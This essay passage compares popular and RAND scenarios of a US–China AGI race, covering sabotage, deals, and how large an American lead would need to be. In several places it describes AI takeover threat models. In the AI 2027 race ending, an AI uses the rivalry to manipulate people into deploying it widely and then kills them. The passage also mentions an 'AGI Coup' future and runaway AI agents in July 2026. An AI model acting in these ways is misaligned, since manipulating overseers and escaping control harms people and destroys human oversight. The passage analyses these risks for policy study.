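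In the four stories where the governments clash, the side that is behind makes the first hostile move. China steals in *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, the lagging state sabotages in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Washington sabotages Chinese companies in romeo's story once it expects to lose. *Plan A* makes a similar prediction about a world without a deal. According to ITmedia, countries that fear domination would have a strong motive to use cyberattacks, sabotage or conventional war before the leader could deploy superintelligence. A government that expects to be weaker next year has less to lose by acting now. The leader shares responsibility, because the other side fears its bid for dominance.

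In *Plan A* the leading power moves first by proposing a deal. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo compared this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because in both the leading power restrains itself to get an agreement. He thinks the United States has more reason to do so with AI, which, unlike nuclear weapons, could turn on its owner or help a president become a dictator. He now thinks Washington should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, though analysts in the story warn against this.

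The AIs are the worst danger in the AI Futures Project's scenarios. In the race ending, according to the summary of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI uses the rivalry with China as an excuse to get people to deploy it more widely. It then kills them, without the two countries fighting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control mainly as one more reason for a rival to intervene. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a long enough lead can prevent loss of control.

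### Is a large American lead safe?

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks disagree most sharply about what happens if the United States gets two years ahead. Aschenbrenner expects China to give up the race, which would leave the Americans time to make their AI safe. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would sabotage the project before it got that far. *Plan A* expects the lead to help persuade Beijing to negotiate, and hardlyworking1 infers that a treaty would be harder to get without the lead.

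These three expectations match the ways a race can end according to the summary of *AI 2027*, "war, a deal, or effective surrender". China's choice would depend partly on what it could still damage and whether it believed American promises. If it could do no damage, it might have to accept Aschenbrenner's terms. Otherwise, it would have to choose between attacking and using the threat of attack to bargain.

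When the Soviet Union was behind in 1945–49, it rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb in four years instead of attacking or giving in. China would likewise have little need to attack or give in if it could still catch up within a few years, but an intelligence explosion that lasted months might not leave it enough time.

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks could also each be right about a different moment. A two-year lead starts as a lead of a few months, so the United States would have to get through a period in which China could still attack before it reached the position Aschenbrenner calls safe. He himself expects the leader to be vulnerable for a while.

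The leader would also have to give up some of its lead for safety. Kokotajlo once polled an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, on this by a show of hands. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article about *Plan A*, the typical answer was that a company would be about three months ahead when it fully automated its research, and would give up a third of that lead for safety. With that lead, a company that paused for the six months Aschenbrenner has in mind could end up three months behind. A show of hands is weak evidence, and the question was about rival companies, not China.

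The AI Futures Project also doubts that the winner of a race would have much of a lead. Yet it attributes China's consent to the deal partly to a significant American lead in 2029. Both can be true if the best American company is barely ahead of its American rivals while all of them are well ahead of China. The 2026 estimates put Chinese models three to seven months behind, so it is uncertain whether the American lead over China will be that large.

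### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task humans can, and describe eight futures that differ in how many actors develop it and who gains from it.

| Future | Who develops AGI | Who gains power | Closest popular story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | The United States | *Situational Awareness*, in part, because allies join the Project |
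| Cold War 2 | Several actors | Rivals of the United States | None |
| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Neither the United States nor its rivals | None |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors, who stop | Nobody | *Plan A*, in part |
| The New '90s | One actor | The United States | *Situational Awareness*; the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One actor | China | The slow branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* |
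| The AGI Coup | One actor | Neither the United States nor its rivals | The race ending of *AI 2027* |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor, who has to stop | Nobody | The war that *Superintelligence Strategy* is meant to prevent |

The four best-known texts mostly leave out futures with several developers. They also include no Chinese victory, except as a warning in Aschenbrenner's essays and on Hendrycks's map of outcomes. A contest between two states is easier to turn into a clear story than one between many companies and countries. But late 2026 looked more like the scenarios in the table with several developers, as several American companies were competing for the lead and Chinese companies were not far behind.

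The Wild Frontier is probably the most serious omission. Pavel and colleagues warn that AGI development by many actors could destabilise the world if non-state groups became much more powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss terrorists, but separately from deterrence, and a threat to bomb datacenters would do little against a small group running a published model on rented computers. *Plan A* addresses this problem with chip tracking and advice against publishing the weights of the best models. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* discuss such groups much less than they discuss China.

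In The Corked Bottle, the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction, according to RAND's summary as reprinted by Geopolitic.ro (2025). In *Plan A*, by contrast, a series of shocks leads to a temporary stop, after which companies resume under a ceiling. The runaway OpenAI agents of July 2026 may have helped start the US–China talks, but the two governments have not agreed to a halt, so it would probably take a much worse accident to bring one about.

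RAND's eight futures are not fully independent of the popular stories, since Pavel and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Kokotajlo as earlier scenario writers. They chose the futures for their impact, not their likelihood, and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They acknowledge that relying on these experts may have led them to focus on technology over other influences. They also assume that AGI will transform the world, which rules out a future like Narayanan and Kapoor's, in which AI spreads slowly and no country wins. None of the eight has the United States and China developing AI side by side under agreed limits, as *Plan A* later proposed.
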